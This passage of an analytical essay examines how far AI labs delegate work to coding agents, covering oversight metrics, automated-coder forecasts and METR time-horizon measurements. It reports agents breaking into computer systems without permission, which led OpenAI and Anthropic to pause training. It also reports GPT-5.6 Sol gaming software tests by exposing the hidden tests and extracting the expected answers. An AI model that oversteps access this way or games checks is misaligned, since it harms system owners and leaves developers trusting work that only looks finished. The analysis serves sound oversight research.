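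The 6% for safety doesn't measure oversight either. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies wanting to track oversight start with three metrics that are relatively easy to collect: how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and which actions AI may take without human approval. Neither OpenAI's September account nor Mint's account of Anthropic's announcement gives numbers for any of these. Companies may track them without publishing the results, and Chan and colleagues suggest reporting some of the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments. Outsiders can see that delegation is growing, but without such figures they can't tell whether oversight is keeping up.

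### Taking work back from agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their AI training after incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems without permission. The pauses show that a company can quickly withdraw some of what it has delegated. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from the results of their own attempts) on its latest models intended for release.

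On 7 August, OpenAI added more security restrictions for its new model, Astra, because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Researchers had mostly moved their work to models with fewer restrictions, and the increase made up for about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

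OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have delegated less to coding agents during these weeks. The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays comes from mid-August, soon after the restrictions began, and the number of experiments per researcher peaked that month. The company had restricted how it trained particular models, but its staff kept giving agents more work.

OpenAI responded reasonably to new information about risk by tightening control where the danger seemed greatest, but it was responding to incidents that had already happened. An organisation with well-calibrated trust would also notice warning signs before an incident, for example by testing whether its monitors catch planted attacks.

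In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. This came closer to withdrawing delegation, because coding agents can't work without tools. Anthropic had also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer, but it kept developing models. According to The Indian Express, it completed training runs for unreleased models in July, between August and September, and between September and October.

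Companies may find it harder to take work back from agents as they reorganise around them. Some teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance dropped in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding office hours. If OpenAI withdrew the agents for long, those researchers would need help from people who have since moved on to other work.

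## Forecasts of automated engineering

Some forecasts of automated engineering are about what AI will be able to do, and others are about what people will let it do unattended. Either kind can come true without the other. By 2028, an agent might be able to maintain a bank's payment system while the bank's auditors still require a person to approve every change. A developer can already leave an agent working on a prototype overnight, even if the agent fails half the time, because a failure does little harm.

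Most published forecasts are about ability. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest time horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By March, Cotra felt that her software forecasts were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, she considered 100 hours a reasonable expectation for December, according to *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026).

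Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, treats the time horizon as how long AI systems can work independently. This turns a forecast of ability into a forecast of unattended work, although a 100-hour horizon wouldn't measure how long anyone would leave the model alone.

Forecasts of what people will let AI do are rarer and less exact. Anthropic has remarked that Claude Code may be a preview of other knowledge work. A May 2026 post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argues that a new capability record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Neither forecast includes a date or a number.

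### The automated coder

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. The group forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The group is forecasting what AI will be able to do, not what it will be permitted to do. Although this definition refers to what a company would prefer, the choice is hypothetical. A company might rather lose its engineers than its AI and still have those engineers read every change the AI makes. The group also says its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down.

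In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median is the date by which a forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The group's August update moved its dates slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

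The original method extends METR's trend until the time horizon reaches the level that the forecaster thinks an automated coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut this level from three years of human work to one, at an 80% success rate, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier:

4 × log₂(3) ≈ 6.3

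The group admits that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. In August, it therefore added two other methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simple version, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that an automated coder would provide and D the doubling time of u − 1, the wait is

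D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for D. These give a wait of about 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table replaces one of his guesses with another value the group discusses.

| Change to Kokotajlo's guesses | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Today's uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
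| The doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder's uplift is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Today's uplift makes the most difference to the forecast, and estimates of it vary widely. The estimate of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study. METR thinks the study underestimated the uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

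Staff surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. In September 2025, the median answer among 30 of Anthropic's heaviest Claude Code users was 1.25, and the geometric mean in the later survey was 4. The AI Futures Project argues that employees probably exaggerate, but that this wouldn't greatly affect the estimated doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown a lot between surveys. It may have grown if employees became more enthusiastic as the tools spread.

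A commenter on the August update raised a more basic objection, that speeding up human programmers is no evidence that AI can work without them. If agents instantly do 95% of an engineer's former coding work and she does the other 5%, she is 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's threshold. But if her 5% is noticing when the agent has misunderstood the job, the other 95% may be worthless without her.

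The full model avoids this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that would level off only above 100%, so AI eventually does all of them. The group considers it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. That may well be right, but the uplift data can't confirm it.

The remaining method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn if it had just built an automated coder.

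All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

Kokotajlo also compares events with *AI 2027*, in which the automated coder arrives 1.75 years after publication. By the group's estimate, events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, the coder would arrive after about 2.3 years, in mid-2027; at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Lifland puts his date later than the model's, partly to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone when his median was 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

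### What usage records could add

These forecasts draw very little on records of how people use coding agents, and the closest input is revenue. In April, the AI Futures Project cited Claude Code's annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion, nine months after its release, as a sign that coding agents had become much more useful. But revenue doesn't measure autonomy, because customers may pay as much for an agent they watch closely as for one they leave alone. The group doesn't list turn length, auto-approval or interruptions among its inputs.

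These would be poor inputs anyway, because default settings and waiting times affect them so much. A more useful input would be how often agents finish real tasks of a given size without human help. That rate would help answer the reader's objection, because it measures what AI does alone rather than how much it speeds people up.

OpenAI published figures of this kind in November 2026. It also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, a question close to the definition of an automated coder. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. To meet the definition, the first answer would have to be all of the team's software engineers. The trade was hypothetical, so the researchers may have overstated what they would give up. Still, their answers illustrate how people can value agents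 more than many of their colleagues while continuing to supervise the agents.

### Time horizons at the edge of the test

Forecasts from time horizons depend on a measure that no longer works well for the best models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | METR has too few tasks of this length |
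| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | The value depends on how METR counts cheating |

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for these models. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The acceleration that many people saw in early 2026 could therefore be partly a statistical artefact.

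GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) describes one case in which the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and another in which it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. A developer who lets an agent run overnight and checks only whether the tests pass could mistake such a solution for a good one.

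The estimated rate of growth also depends on the tasks used. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 4.3 months (METR, 2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland use 4 and 4.5 months. METR may also be overestimating the best models' horizons, because its estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy. METR thinks correcting for this could lower the horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60% (METR, 2026).

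*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even so, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

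Time horizons in software are also a poor guide to other work. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. An automated coder might still struggle to book a flight on an ordinary website.

### Half the time is not enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can save an engineer hours if she checks its work and redoes the failures. If she leaves it to do five tasks in a row, each depending on the one before, it will complete all five only about 3% of the time. That rises to about 33% if the agent's success rate on each task is 80%, and to about 90% if it is 98%.

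The curve that METR fits gives the length of task for any success rate p. With h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness, as before, that length is

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/b)

If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 1/4 of the 50% horizon, and the 98% horizon is 1/49 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 98% horizon of about 20 minutes.

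Requiring a higher success rate therefore delays when unattended work makes sense. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, although it can't yet measure the 99% horizon accurately. If all horizons double every 131 days, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about nine months after the 50% horizon does, and the 98% horizon about two years after. These delays assume a b of 1, which is only illustrative, and a steeper curve would shorten them.

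People might not have to wait that long if they could tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest this is partly possible. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who could recognise the first group could leave GPT-5 alone with those tasks, even though its average success rate across all tasks of this length was only about half. This would require the functionally specific trust that Lee and See describe.

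METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes unattended work risky. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and that all can be scored automatically. In such a test, an agent that deletes a file and then restores it may do as well as one that never deleted it, although customers may notice the same kind of mistake in a live database.

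### OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

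In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted agents' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In November, he argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI completed with 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

Naam and OpenAI could both be right. Suppose we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range, and draw METR's curve through them.

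| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

Agents became much better at long tasks, but the length of task they could complete 80% of the time hardly changed. The last row is very uncertain, because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been about 36 minutes. So these figures are compatible with Naam's reading but don't establish it.

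Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's tasks are still better evidence for forecasting delegation than METR's original ones, because OpenAI's were work that people wanted done. But OpenAI's researchers already delegate to agents that fall short of 80% success. At customer prices, the median researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% from September. If researchers delegate this much to agents that often fail, higher success rates may affect how closely they supervise agents more than how much they delegate.

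### Extending the running times

One could also try to forecast unattended work directly from how long agents run. In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile turn grew from 25 minutes to 45 in about 3.3 months, which gives a doubling time of

3.3 / log₂(45/25) ≈ 3.9 months

At that rate, growth from 45 minutes to eight hours would take about another 13 months, so one turn in a thousand would last a full working day by about February 2027. METR's horizons double about as fast, but this is weak support for the projection because the two measure different things, and the match could easily be a coincidence.

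The forecast also depends on ending the data in early January, just before the series fell. If the figure was 42 minutes in mid-February, three minutes lower, the doubling time becomes about six months, and the forecast date for an eight-hour turn moves ten months later, to about December 2027.

Even if the longest turns had kept growing, they would still be only one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds for months, so extrapolating it in the same way gives about 45 seconds in February 2027.

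Faster models would further slow the growth in turn length. If the jobs people gave agents doubled in size every four months, they would be eight times as large after a year. If the agents also became twice as fast in that year, turns would be only four times as long, doubling every six months. People would still be delegating as much as in the first forecast.

### The slower view

Like Lifland, Halstead expects the automated coder to arrive later than the AI Futures Project's model predicts. The model gave him a 70% chance of its arrival by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035, but he thought these estimates were too confident. His final figures leave a 20% chance that it arrives after January 2035 or never.

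One of Lifland's concerns is that agents may improve more slowly at reasoning soundly and doing what people intend than at technical skills, and that the growth in coding uplift might then slow. This matters for delegation because people would have good reason to keep supervising an agent that writes excellent code for the wrong purpose. Lifland adds that a shortage of good training data could delay the automated coder a little.

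Agents may also improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, according to Newsroom America. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Agents might therefore improve least at the planning that people still mostly do themselves. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

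A forecaster who extrapolates from coding uplift could also overestimate how quickly finished software will follow, because the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Developers may have AI write most of their code but still decide for themselves what to release, and they may not have many more good ideas than before.

Other evidence suggests faster progress. METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express. Halstead also mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste (roughly, the ability to pick promising experiments) on tasks whose answers can be checked. Both findings are about what models can do, so they don't show how long people will let models work unsupervised.

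### OpenAI's target

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This date is close to Kokotajlo's, but it is a goal, and a company may set a goal it expects to miss. An ambitious goal can also help it attract staff and investors. But OpenAI can put money and computing power into meeting its target, and by its own measurements it met the previous one, an automated research intern by September 2026.

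OpenAI describes the future researcher as a system that can work under human supervision, so the company could reach the target without leaving any research unattended. It also says it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. Its chief scientist hopes the whole industry will slow down, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

### Evidence to look for in 2027

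OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks offers a fairly direct test. Between March and October, the odds of unaided success grew by a factor of 3.6. If the odds keep growing at that pace, agents will complete about 66% of these tasks on their own in May 2027 and about 87% in December. A success rate still below 50% at the end of the year would be evidence for the slower view, unless the researchers had moved to much harder tasks.

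Even 87% would show only that agents could work alone more often. To show whether people let them, OpenAI would also have to report how often researchers step in on tasks that agents would have completed without help. People would be granting more autonomy if researchers stepped in less often on these tasks as success rose, but delegation would be lagging behind ability if that rate stayed the same.

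If the faster view is right, users doing ordinary software work will make a smaller share of the planning decisions than the roughly 70% they made in Anthropic's study. A fall to 50% among the same users, on the same kinds of work, would be much stronger evidence for this view than longer turns. If the amount of finished software also grew about as fast as the amount of code, that would suggest agents were taking over more than writing the code.

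Permission settings will be useful evidence only where people choose them. If many Claude Code users switched from auto mode back to manual approval after a serious incident, that would support the slower view, even if models kept improving. Longer METR time horizons and higher revenue would fit both views, since people can buy more work from better agents and still check it.
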